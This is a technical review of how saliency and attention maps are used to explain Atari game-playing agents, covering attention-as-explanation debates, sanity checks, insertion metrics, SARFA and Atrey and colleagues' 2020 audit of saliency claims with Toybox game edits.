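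They found signs of this by comparing attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the derivative of the output, and the change in the output when the word is left out. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the derivatives was about 0.44 with a recurrent encoder and about 0.67 with an encoder that handles each word separately. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking, and 0 would mean no relation.

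Their second objection is that different weights can give the same output. In the three-position example, weights of 0, 0.575 and 0.425 also give an answer of 5.4, although the position that was brightest is now black. Jain and Wallace searched for such alternatives in real networks and often found them. For one hostile film review, the original map highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the network gave the review a 1% chance of being positive in both cases. Randomly shuffling this review's weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. One exception was a network that recognised diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its weights did change the result, probably because a few words are enough to identify the disease.

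Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a map offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace set the weights by hand, separately for each text, whereas a real network computes them with the same trained layer every time. They managed to train whole networks that made the same predictions with different weights, but these weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that handles each word separately. On film reviews it scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones, so the original weights contained information about which words matter.

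Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the correlation results, and said that the alternatives should concern anyone looking for the one true account of a decision. They also trained the network with equal weights on every word, which made almost no difference to accuracy on two news tasks. They concluded that attention can't explain a network's decisions if the network doesn't need it.

Both sides' results are consistent with attention weights being a noisy guide to importance. Serrano and Smith (2019) reached the same conclusion in *Is Attention Interpretable?* after removing items from the attention layer until the network changed its decision. Newer research on language models also supports caution. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined models told not to use a certain word and found almost the same attention to the instruction whether or not they obeyed it.

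### What carries over to games

The problem of mixing partly applies to game agents. Serrano and Smith found that networks which mix only neighbouring words changed their decision after far fewer removals than recurrent ones, which suggests that the important information had stayed in place. Game agents are closer to the networks that mix only neighbouring words, because their convolutional layers combine only nearby pixels. In Mott and colleagues' agent, each grid position starts from a patch about 20 pixels wide on a screen 160 pixels wide. But its vision network has a memory that passes information to neighbouring positions at every step, so a trace of an object could cross the screen in about 20 steps. As with the blurred maps, the current map doesn't show what the agent remembers from earlier frames.

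The second objection probably carries over too. An agent has few actions to choose from, and halfway down an empty corridor in Ms. Pac-Man almost any weights would produce the same action. The place code in Mott and colleagues' agent weakens the objection somewhat, because moving weight to an identical object elsewhere changes the answer. Shuffling the weights during play, as Jain and Wallace did with text, would show how much the place code helps, but neither Mott and colleagues nor Nikulin and colleagues report doing so.

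Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test has a close counterpart in games. Nikulin and colleagues compared their better-playing agent with the same network without attention, which amounts to giving every position the same weight. The average scores in Breakout were 624 with attention and 618 without. This is the "free lunch" of their title, because adding the maps did not lower performance, but it also means a network can play Breakout about as well without attention. Mott and colleagues' agent did depend on its queries. When they trained versions with fixed queries on seven games, the median score fell from 541% of the human level to 275%, although the score in Seaquest rose.

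### Inverting the map

Itaya, Hirakawa and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Explanation using Attention Mechanism in Actor-Critic-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent two attention maps, one for the policy and one for the state value. The maps' weights range from 0 to 1 and multiply the activations. To test the policy map, they replaced each weight M with 1 − M, which swapped the bright and dark areas, and had the agent play 100 games.

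| Game | Average score, normal map | Inverted map | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 640.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 5,314.1 | 194.4 | 247.8 |
| Space Invaders | 19,212.5 | 420.2 | 142.1 |
| Beamrider | 27,671.1 | 2,063.9 | 356.5 |
| Fishing Derby | 34.3 | −74.7 | −93.1 |
| Seaquest | 6,701.9 | 280.6 | 82.8 |

Itaya and colleagues concluded that the bright areas are the useful ones because the agent's performance collapsed when the attention map was inverted. But it might have collapsed even if the bright areas were no more useful than the rest. For example, a map with a weight of 0.9 everywhere singles out nothing, yet inverting it would shrink every activation to a ninth of its usual size, and the later layers could easily fail because they were not trained on activations that small. A fairer test, which the experiment did not include, would also shuffle the weights around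 the screen and check that inverting them does more damage than shuffling.

They also altered the picture in Seaquest. When they added a fish just after the agent had destroyed one, the agent attacked the new fish. When they pasted in a full oxygen bar while the submarine was rising to refill, the policy map immediately stopped highlighting the bar. The submarine kept rising for the next two frames shown, then dived. They took this as evidence that the oxygen level drives the behaviour, but a submarine also rises and then dives on a normal refill. They needed to compare this with the same moment without the pasted bar.

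### Comparison with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues also compared the maps with where people look, using eye-tracker recordings of people playing Atari games. One of their measures was the chance that the map is brighter at a point where the player looked than at a point where players looked in other frames, so guessing would score 0.5. Their better-playing agent scored between 0.52 and 0.53 in three games, 0.66 in Space Invaders and 0.45 in Seaquest. The version with sharp maps scored 0.69 in Seaquest but 0.42 in Space Invaders. They wrote that all the models did better than random, but in their results this was not true of every game.

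Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made a larger comparison in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. Their agents had no attention layer, so the researchers drew the maps with the blur method and compared them with the predictions of a network trained on human gaze. Over six games, the average correlation was 0.170 for agents with random weights and 0.320 after training, and similarity to human gaze rose along with the score. More than half of the final correlation was present before the agents had learned anything, presumably because conspicuous objects stand out to both people and untrained networks.

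A map is *faithful* if it shows what the agent really used, and *plausible* if it looks convincing to people. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) notes that an explanation can be either one without the other. Agreement with human gaze measures plausibility. Guo and colleagues' gaze-predicting network makes its maps without using the agent, but they had a correlation of 0.562 with real human gaze, so they would score well as explanations of any agent, even one that moves at random. In the hint-pixel experiment, by contrast, the correct map of an overfit agent highlighted a row of pixels that a human player would ignore.

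Guo and colleagues point out that people can also keep track of things without looking at them, so a mismatch doesn't prove that an agent uses the wrong information either. They recommend using the comparison to find interesting frames, then changing the game to test what the agent does.

### Verdicts

The tests mostly concern where information enters the network, but the best-known claims are about strategy. Atrey and colleagues found the same gap in their survey, where none of the nine claims based on attention came with a further experiment.

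| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mott and colleagues: the agent mainly uses information from the bright areas | Held | Scores stayed broadly similar in four games without the low weights |
| Mott and colleagues: the Seaquest agent reacts to enemies in unfamiliar places | Held, in one episode | It fired at the pasted fish |
| Mott and colleagues: trip-wires trigger the agent's moves | Untested | They did not move or remove a trip-wire |
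| Mott and colleagues: the agent scans paths and picks safe ones | Untested | The blur comparison shows sensitivity, not choice between paths |
| Nikulin and colleagues: the agent sees shooting through the tunnel as a good strategy | Untested | The evidence is selected frames |
| Nikulin and colleagues: low oxygen on the bar makes the submarine rise | Untested | Itaya and colleagues' test used another agent and had no comparison run |
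| Nikulin and colleagues: all the models match human gaze better than chance | Narrowed | Some scores are below chance |
| Itaya and colleagues: the bright areas are the useful ones | Untested | Inversion could ruin play whatever the map marks |

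## Whether the maps depend on what the agent learned, 2018 to 2026

Guo and colleagues' blur maps agreed somewhat with human gaze even when the agents had random weights, so part of a map can come from the screen and the network's design. Nobody can tell how large that part is from a trained agent's map alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed destroying what the network has learned and seeing whether the map changes. The paper tested image classifiers, which name the object in a picture. Huber and colleagues later ran the same test on Atari agents.

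### Destroying a network layer by layer

The sanity check has four steps:

1. Draw the trained network's map for one picture.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers, keep the other layers, and draw the map for the same picture again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well and draw another map, and so on until no learned weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

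A map that stays the same throughout can't be showing anything the network learned.

Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation ranks each map's pixels by importance and compares the two rankings. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares the maps one small window at a time. A third measure compares the directions of the maps' edges. In a companion test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and checked whether the maps differed from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

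Plain gradient maps, the same kind as the Jacobian maps that Wang and colleagues drew for Enduro, passed. So did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient backwards through the network but sets negative values to zero at each layer. This gives cleaner pictures, but they hardly changed even when every weight was random.

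The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues showed how a convolutional layer can produce this effect. In a flat part of the input image, the same pattern of units is active around every pixel, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, whether the filters are random or learned.

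Integrated gradients, a popular method, gave a mixed result. It adds up gradients along a path from a blank picture to the real one and multiplies each pixel's total by its brightness. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had random weights. But someone looking only at the map would have missed that its plus and minus signs had become scrambled. When signs were counted, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

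### Objections to the test

The first dispute was also about the signs. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), an earlier paper by the same group, reported that trained and random networks give similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied in a note that integrated gradients pass the test if the signs are kept.

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) made the deeper objection that even a perfectly accurate method can produce matching maps for a trained network and a random one. Many of the test pictures showed a single object in the middle, such as a handwritten digit on a black background. The correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network also responds to the digit because there is nothing else to respond to.

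To avoid this, they invented tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, the network had to decide whether half of the digit was missing. In another, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the right answer. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks. With the photographs, its map of the trained network highlighted only the espresso, while its map of a random network covered both halves.

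Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two causes of a contradiction between two tests. Guided backpropagation does worse than plain gradients in the sanity check, but it did clearly better when they covered the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's output.

The first is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

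(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 1 and C is 0.01. Two identical maps have a covariance of 1, and the factor is 2.01 / 2.01 = 1. Two unrelated maps have a covariance of 0, and the factor is 0.01 / 2.01, or about 0.005. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would therefore get a nearly perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are naturally noisy, which gives them an unfair advantage.

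The second cause is that randomising from the output down leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the higher layers can't either, whatever their weights, so an accurate map must stay dark over the lake. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. According to a theorem in the paper, if one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group contribute more is about 6% or less. Binder and colleagues still accept that a map should change when the weights do. They conclude that the check can be used to pass or fail a method, but not to rank the methods that pass.

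Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages the maps over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture to remove noise. The other randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes, so it needs no measure of similarity. In the second version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, the reverse of the 2018 result. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods passed when the test was treated as yes-or-no, but all scored poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, a map of random values ranked slightly above methods such as GradCAM.

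Researchers still use the check, but with more care about how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which is about a network for medical images, the result depended heavily on the measure. After randomisation, the network's built-in map had a similarity of 0.963 to the original by one common measure, but the most important tenth of the patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

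A pass therefore shows only that the learned weights affect the map in some way, and the map can still be wrong about everything else. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, likewise treats sensitivity to the weights as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

A failed test can be more informative, but only if the correct map would have changed. In Pong, two maps may look alike just because most of the screen is empty. Blurring an empty patch of background changes no pixels, so a blur map must be dark there for any network, trained or random. Almost nothing but the ball, the paddles and the score can light up.

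Even when a network passes, the check can show that part of its saliency comes from the architecture rather than from training. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied the check to networks that plan delivery routes by choosing actions step by step, as game agents do. All of them passed, but part of one design's saliency remained when the weights were random.

### The same test on Atari agents

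Huber and colleagues trained DQN agents on Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. The agents played the second and fourth of these games very well and the other two badly. For 1,000 states of each game, the researchers drew maps with five methods, all of which change the screen and watch the output:

- *Occlusion Sensitivity* covers one small square at a time and measures the fall in the chosen action's Q-value.
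- *Noise Sensitivity* is Greydanus and colleagues' blur method.
- *SARFA* can use either kind of change but has a different score, explained below.
- *RISE* hides random parts of the whole screen many times over, and gives a pixel credit if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible.
- *LIME* divides the screen into segments, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple model that gives each segment a weight.

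Most of the methods depended on the learned weights about as much as the best methods for image classifiers did. LIME did poorly on the one of the three similarity measures that compares edges, but the researchers found a harmless explanation. LIME divides a given screen into the same segments whatever the weights are, so their outlines appear in every map.

The blur method had a more serious problem. When Huber and colleagues randomised only the output layer, the blur method's maps changed much less than those of Occlusion Sensitivity. This matters because the output layer turns what the network has detected into a value for each action. To find the cause, they altered one part of the method at a time. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference, but keeping the blur and scoring only the chosen action made the maps far more dependent on the output layer, which showed that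 the fault lay in the score.

The original score, half the sum of the squared changes in all the outputs, also counts a blur that raises every logit equally, although the action probabilities stay the same. If a blur adds 1 to each of the logits 2, 1 and 0, then

S = ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5

Now suppose blurring another patch changes the logits to 1, 2 and 0. The agent then prefers the second action to the first, but S = ½(1² + 1² + 0²) = 1, which is lower than the score for the patch that changes nothing.

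The same sum of squares probably explains the result with the random output layer. Each output is a weighted total of the activations in the last hidden layer. If a blur strongly disturbs those activations, almost any set of weights will produce large changes in some of the outputs, and the sum doesn't show which ones. The map then mostly shows how much blurring each patch disturbs the hidden layer. A single action's output depends much more on the particular weights that lead to it.

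Binder and colleagues' objection partly applies here, since an accurate map should keep some of its structure while the lower layers are intact. But the two versions of the blur method used the same network and the same blur, so the inherited structure can't explain the difference between them. This narrows the claim that blur maps reflect what the agent learned, because they do so much less well for the last step, from what the network detects to what it does. Huber and colleagues tested this on DQN agents and Q-values, whereas Greydanus and colleagues used actor-critic agents and logits, so the result is strong but indirect evidence about the original maps. Claims about strategy based on those maps, such as the one about aiming at individual aliens, lose some support and remain untested.

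### SARFA, a score for one decision

Scoring only the chosen action does not fully solve the problem. If blurring a patch adds 1 to every Q-value, the chosen action's Q-value also rises by 1, so the patch still counts as important. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) had already proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a score that ignores such uniform shifts.

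In their main example, the chess program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but removing it makes White's position worse whatever White plays. The methods of Greydanus and colleagues and of Iyer and colleagues therefore mark White's queen as important. They also mark a black pawn whose removal would improve a different bishop move.

SARFA deals with these two cases separately. It first turns the Q-values into probabilities, in the way that a network does with logits, and measures how much the chosen action's probability falls when something on the board or screen changes:

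Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

Here â is the chosen action, s is the original state and s′ is the changed one. Then it leaves out the chosen action, calculates probabilities for the remaining actions alone, and measures how much these have changed with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero if they are the same as before. The final score S combines the two:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

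S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

This is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

If a blur adds 1 to all three Q-values of the earlier example agent (2, 1 and 0), the action probabilities stay the same, so Δp = 0 and S = 0. If a blur lowers only the first Q-value, from 2 to 1, the first action's probability falls from 67% to 42%, so Δp = 0.24. The other two actions keep the same probabilities relative to each other, so D = 0, K = 1 and S = 0.39. If a blur instead raises the third Q-value from 0 to 3, Δp is larger, at 0.42, because the third action now has the highest Q-value. But K drops to 0.55, so S is 0.48 instead of the 0.59 it would be if K were 1.

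Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 chess players, who tried to solve puzzles with or without a map of Stockfish's move. The players solved 56.7% of the puzzles without a map and 72.4% with a SARFA map. With maps from the older scores, they solved only 40.8% (Greydanus and colleagues' score) and 24.6% (Iyer and colleagues'). SARFA also agreed best with the pieces that three experts had marked as important in 100 puzzles. These results show that SARFA gives people good hints, but not that it describes how Stockfish chose the move, because a map could highlight the right pieces even if the program had found the move another way.

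SARFA is also designed to leave out whatever affects only the value of the position. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, though all the other methods regularly did. This is an improvement for explaining why the agent moved left, but it could hide a dependence on the score, such as the one Zahavy and colleagues suspected in Breakout.

### Uncovering the most important pixels first

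Huber and colleagues added a second test, the *insertion metric*, because a map can pass the sanity check without marking the right pixels. This metric reverses input degradation by starting with the whole screen covered and uncovering the highest-ranked pixels first. The researchers did not use the usual form, the *deletion metric*, which covers those pixels first, because it is too close to the way these maps are made.

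At each step they uncovered 84 pixels, about 1.2% of the screen, and recorded the output for the action the agent had chosen on the full screen. They then measured the area under the curve of these outputs. An output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the first tenth of the pixels and then stays at 1 gives an area of 0.95, while one that rises steadily from 0 to 1 until the last pixel gives 0.5.

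They ran four variants for each game. The cover was either black or made of random pixel values. The output was either the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the position is, or the advantage, which reflects the choice of action. As a baseline, they also scored maps made of random numbers. These are the results for the advantage:

| Game | Cover | Blur method | Best of all methods | Random map |
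|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | Black | 0.15 | 1.70 (SARFA) | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Random | −0.03 | −0.01 (RISE) | −0.22 |
| Breakout | Black | 0.19 | 0.71 (LIME) | 0.07 |
| Breakout | Random | −1.52 | 0.85 (RISE) | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | Black | 0.20 | 1.22 (SARFA) | 0.16 |
| Frostbite | Random | 0.38 | 0.38 (blur method) | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 0.26 | 0.59 (SARFA) | 0.13 |
| Space Invaders | Random | 0.83 | 0.87 (LIME) | 0.89 |

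No method did well on every variant. With random covers, random maps scored 0.40 in Frostbite, where no method scored above 0.38, and 0.89 in Space Invaders, where no method scored above 0.87. Across all 16 combinations of game and variant, including those for the Q-value, the blur method scored below random maps in five.

The two wins for random maps are effectively ties. The margin is 0.02 in both games, while the random maps' scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 4.2 across states. A tie with random maps is still a poor result, especially since Huber and colleagues had tried 4,918 combinations of settings to do well on this metric.

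Much of the problem was that the maps were drawn with one kind of cover and tested with another. SARFA and Occlusion Sensitivity both drew their maps with black patches, and they did well when the test also used black. The researchers then redrew the maps with a blur for SARFA and grey patches for Occlusion Sensitivity. Both now beat random maps in the two games where every method had failed to do so. SARFA scored 0.73 in Frostbite and 1.02 in Space Invaders, and Occlusion Sensitivity scored 0.66 and 1.04. But they lost most of their lead when the test used black. On the Q-value in Ms. Pac-Man, changing the patches from black to grey raised Occlusion Sensitivity's score from 0.54 to 2.98 when the test used random covers, but lowered it from 3.08 to 0.32 when the test used black, below the random map's 0.53.

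So such a map shows how sensitive the agent is to one kind of damage to the screen. The claim that it marks the pixels that matter most to the agent is true only for some covers and some outputs, so it is another narrowed claim.

The metric also has weaknesses. Huber and colleagues divided each Q-value by the Q-value of the full screen, so every curve ends at 1. Yet Occlusion Sensitivity scored 5.65 in Frostbite with black covers. An area that large suggests that the agent gave many partly covered screens far higher Q-values than the real one, and this counts as success under the metric. No game produces such screens, so the agent's response to them may have little to do with how it plays.

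### A machine whose workings are known

Nobody knows the truth about the network, so all of these tests compare a map with something else. One solution is to try the methods on a machine that people understand completely. In 2017, Jonas and Kording did this for neuroscience by studying the MOS 6502, a simple computer chip, as if it were a brain. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026), Jonas and Kording used standard methods such as mapping the connections and disabling parts to see what stopped working. Even with all the data they could want, they got results that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip is organised.

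The Atari 2600 runs on a cheaper version of the same chip. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the console in software so that researchers can try gradient-based methods on it, which was impossible with the original chip. Calculating a gradient requires outputs that change smoothly, but a program either takes a branch or doesn't. Their software runs every step exactly as the real console would, and calculates gradients from a smooth approximation of that step. They made two independent versions, and both matched the standard software in every byte of memory and every pixel in tests on 64 games.

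Maier and colleagues also give one demonstration, in Space Invaders, where pushing the joystick to the right moves the player's cannon. The ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero, because the cannon's position is a whole number and a tiny push doesn't change it. A researcher who trusted this gradient would conclude that the joystick has no effect. With a smooth approximation of the position added, the gradient fell entirely on the cannon's edges, had the right sign for left and right, and was zero for up and down. Maier and colleagues could check all of this because they know how the console works.

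Maier and colleagues have so far shown that such checks are possible. They have not compared methods of drawing maps or studied a trained agent. An exact model of the console shows how the joystick affects the screen, but a saliency map of an agent is about how the screen affects the agent's choice through the network's learned weights. They describe the extension to learned agents as future work.

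## The 2020 audit of saliency claims

An explanation based on a saliency map can be wrong even if the map passes a sanity check. In a paper for ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference, Atrey and colleagues examined the explanations themselves. They first collected claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps. They then wrote three new hypotheses and tested them in three experiments on their own agents. The experiments did not test the collected claims.

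### What the survey counted

Atrey and colleagues began with 90 papers that cite the work behind four kinds of saliency map. In 11 of these papers, they found 46 claims that used a map as evidence about an agent. For each claim, they noted whether it gave a reason for the agent's behaviour and whether its authors had run an experiment to check that reason.

| Kind of map | Claims | Give an explanation | Came with an experiment |
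|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims treat the bright areas as what the agent is focusing on, and 40 (87%) also explain what the agent is doing with them. Only three claims (7%) came with an experiment that tested them. The other papers may still have included experiments. Greydanus and colleagues, for instance, ran their hint-pixel test, but it tested the maps rather than any of their eight claims on the list.

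These figures depend heavily on what counts as one claim. Seventeen of the 46 come from a 2018 paper by Yang and colleagues, whose agent marks two regions of the screen at a time, called "gazes". Several of the seventeen seem to describe successive moments in one game of Ms. Pac-Man, in which she heads for the last pellet, a red ghost appears beside it, she turns away, and the ghosts close in. Someone else might have counted these as one claim. When papers are counted instead of claims, two of 11, or 18%, have a follow-up experiment.

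Deciding what counts as an explanation was also difficult. In the text, Atrey and colleagues use Zahavy and colleagues' remark about the Breakout score as an example of an explanation that researchers thought of first and then checked against a saliency map, but in their list of claims they mark the same remark as giving no explanation. The list also has a couple of smaller errors. The heading limits the list to Atari games, but one claim concerns a racing car with a brake that can be pressed more or less hard, which an Atari joystick doesn't allow. Another claim, filed under Breakout, describes an agent turning left to shoot a target. These errors don't change the overall finding that hardly any researchers tested their explanations.

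### The three claims that came with a test

Annasamy and Sycara made two of the three claims in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018). They built a version of DQN that stores 20 "keys" for each action. Each key is a list of numbers tied to a fixed return, such as 25. To compute an action's Q-value, the network compares its activations for the current screen with that action's keys, then averages the keys' returns, weighted by how well each key matches. A decoder trained to rebuild screens from activations can also turn a key into a picture, which gives a rough idea of the screens on which the agent predicts a return of 25 from, say, moving right.

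For Ms. Pac-Man, these pictures were full of yellow blobs. Annasamy and Sycara guessed that the blobs were Ms. Pac-Man in many places, and that the agent had memorised which way to go from each. To test this, they added one pellet beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and made the same moves as before.

In Space Invaders, the researchers' agent tended to shoot from the far left, which worked well against the triangle of aliens it usually faced at that stage. When the researchers turned the triangle upside down, the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear the aliens.

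The third claim comes from Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They trained a network to generate realistic game screens, then searched for screens where the agent gives a chosen action a high Q-value. In Seaquest, many of these screens showed the oxygen nearly gone. This happened for every action, not just for "up", where it would make sense because the submarine has to surface. The researchers concluded that the agent "has not understood the importance of resurfacing". They then watched it play several games, and it died mostly from suffocation rather than from hitting enemies.

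All three tests came out as the researchers expected, so the three claims held as claims about behaviour. The evidence is thin, because Annasamy and Sycara describe only a few handmade screens and do not report how many they tried or how often the agent failed. Their explanation, that the agent memorised positions, is less secure than the behaviour itself. When they predicted the agent's action by matching the screen to the decoded pictures, they were right about 31% of the time at best, compared with 11% for guessing among nine actions. They say a score of 80 to 90% would have been a sign that the agent was memorising whole arrangements of objects. They suggest that the decoder may account for part of the gap, because its training images never included a key.

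All three tested claims are also about an agent's weakness. Nobody on the list tested a claim that an agent had learned something clever, which is harder to confirm. One well-chosen screen is enough to show that an agent can fail, but a claim like "the agent aims at this alien" predicts that it will succeed on many screens. We therefore can't infer much about the other 43 claims from the good record of these three.

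None of the three claims really came from a saliency map. The survey lists the first two under object maps and the third under blur maps, but Annasamy and Sycara worked from decoded keys and recordings of play, and Rupprecht and colleagues worked from generated screens. Rupprecht and colleagues did compute a gradient map, but only to help their generator reproduce small, important things accurately, like the ball in Pong, and they state that they do not use it to explain the agent's behaviour. The survey also describes their follow-up as collecting more saliency samples from several runs, but they actually looked at how the agent died. Without these three, the list has 43 claims and no experiments, so the survey, if anything, overstated how often claims from saliency maps were tested.

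The Seaquest result is also a reason not to generalise from one agent to another. Nikulin and colleagues reported that their agent watched the oxygen bar and surfaced when oxygen ran low, whereas Rupprecht and colleagues' agent suffocated. Both reports can be true because they describe different networks.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

To test saliency claims, Atrey and colleagues first drew a causal diagram. The game has a hidden *state*, which includes the position of every object and the score. The game renders the state as pixels, the network turns the pixels into logits, and the logits determine an action. The action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. The behaviour a spectator sees results from many such cycles.

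Blurring changes the pixels but not the game state, so the network receives a picture that the drawing routine would not have made. If researchers instead edit the state, for example by moving a brick, the routine draws the new screen as usual, and every later step works as it does in an ordinary game.

Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change:

- A *distortion* alters pixels but not the state. Blurring is one.
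- A *semantics-preserving* change alters the state but leaves the concept of interest alone. If the concept is "a tunnel in the wall", mirroring the wall is an example.
- A *fat-hand* change alters the concept too, usually by accident. The term comes from research on causality, and the example they give is teleporting the player to a new position.

The same edit can fall into different classes depending on the claim. Shifting the wall in Breakout preserves the tunnel but changes its distance from the ball, which matters if the claim is about aiming.

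Toybox, a set of Atari games rewritten by the same research group, made the edits possible. *ToyBox: Better Atari Environments for Testing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) explains that the standard Atari software gives researchers the game's state only as an image or as 1,024 bits of console memory. With Toybox, they can pause the game, export its state as readable text, change it, and resume. Toybox also runs about two to four times as fast.

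Toybox games are inexact copies of the Atari originals. Tosch and colleagues had no access to the original source code, and they found errors even in the manuals (the Breakout manual mentions a row of bricks that does not exist). To check the likeness, they trained ten agents with each of three learning methods and compared the scores in the two versions. The rankings were roughly the same. A Toybox result therefore applies to a close approximation of the Atari game, which is good enough for most purposes. Atrey and colleagues add that researchers could make some of the same changes without Toybox by carefully repainting the screen, though this would take more work.

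The researchers trained agents on Breakout and Amidar for 40 million iterations using A2C with default settings. They watched several games with the saliency maps displayed, picked out behaviour that seemed unusual, interesting or well known, and wrote three hypotheses in the audit's standard form.

### The tunnel in a different place

The first hypothesis was the well-known claim that the agent recognises a partly finished tunnel and steers the ball there. Atrey and colleagues reasoned that, if this is right, the bright patch in the saliency map should follow the tunnel when the tunnel moves.

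When the researchers mirrored the wall, the bright patch did not follow the tunnel, even when they mirrored the ball and paddle too. They then slid the wall sideways by different amounts. The tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, the tunnel's distance from it might have explained the change, so they repeated the shifts with the ball and paddle at the far left. The saliency still depended on where the tunnel was. They concluded that location was at least partly responsible for the bright patch.

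This is a good reason not to read "tunnel" into the original map, but a much weaker reason to think that the agent does not aim at tunnels. Zahavy and colleagues' Breakout agent dug on the left side of the wall. An agent that has encountered tunnels only on the left might aim at those but fail to use one on the right. Such a network can treat the two sides differently because its later layers have separate weights for different parts of the screen. The agent would fail this test, but the right verdict on the claim would be "narrowed", because it would still aim at tunnels on the left.

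The evidence is also slight, because Atrey and colleagues compared saliency maps for altered versions of a frame by eye and did not measure how much the saliency changed. It is also unclear which output the maps explain. In the text, red areas matter for choosing actions, but in the caption, blue areas do, and red areas matter for estimating the reward. Greydanus and colleagues coloured their maps the same way as the caption. If the caption is right and the patch on the tunnel is red, the experiment was about the critic, which estimates reward, and not the actor, which chooses actions.

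Tosch and colleagues had already run a more direct test in their 2019 paper on Toybox, checking whether an agent would finish a tunnel that was one brick short. For every brick in the wall, they removed all the others in its column, let the agent play, and timed how long it took to hit the remaining brick. An agent that could aim should go for that brick wherever it is, so the times should at least be similar on the left and the right. But the agent hit the brick very quickly when it was in one column near the centre, somewhat more slowly when it was in the next column or in a few positions at the upper left, and took about equally long everywhere else. In the recordings, it kept hitting the ball to the same few places whatever the wall looked like.

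This test measures behaviour, so it gives evidence about aiming that a saliency map can't. The agent was a single network trained with a different method, PPO, and it showed no sign of aiming. This result narrows the general claim that Breakout agents learn to aim at tunnels. Whether the DeepMind agent of 2015 or Greydanus and colleagues' agent did so remains untested.

### The Amidar score

Amidar is a maze game a little like Pac-Man, in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the score display was often as salient as the player's figure, and suggested that the agent was using the score to navigate. This is plausible because Amidar plays out the same way every time. The score therefore shows how far the game has progressed, and an agent could learn what to do at each score.

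They changed the displayed score in four ways:

- *Intermittent reset*: it drops to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- *Random*: it jumps to a number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- *Fixed*: it stays at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- *Decremented*: it starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 at every time step.

The researchers ran 50 samples of 1,000 time steps each. The agent did worse under all four changes, by differing amounts, usually because it died early. Yet the saliency of the score display hardly differed from that in a normal game. The researchers concluded that the maps do not determine the agent's behaviour, since similar maps accompanied quite different results.

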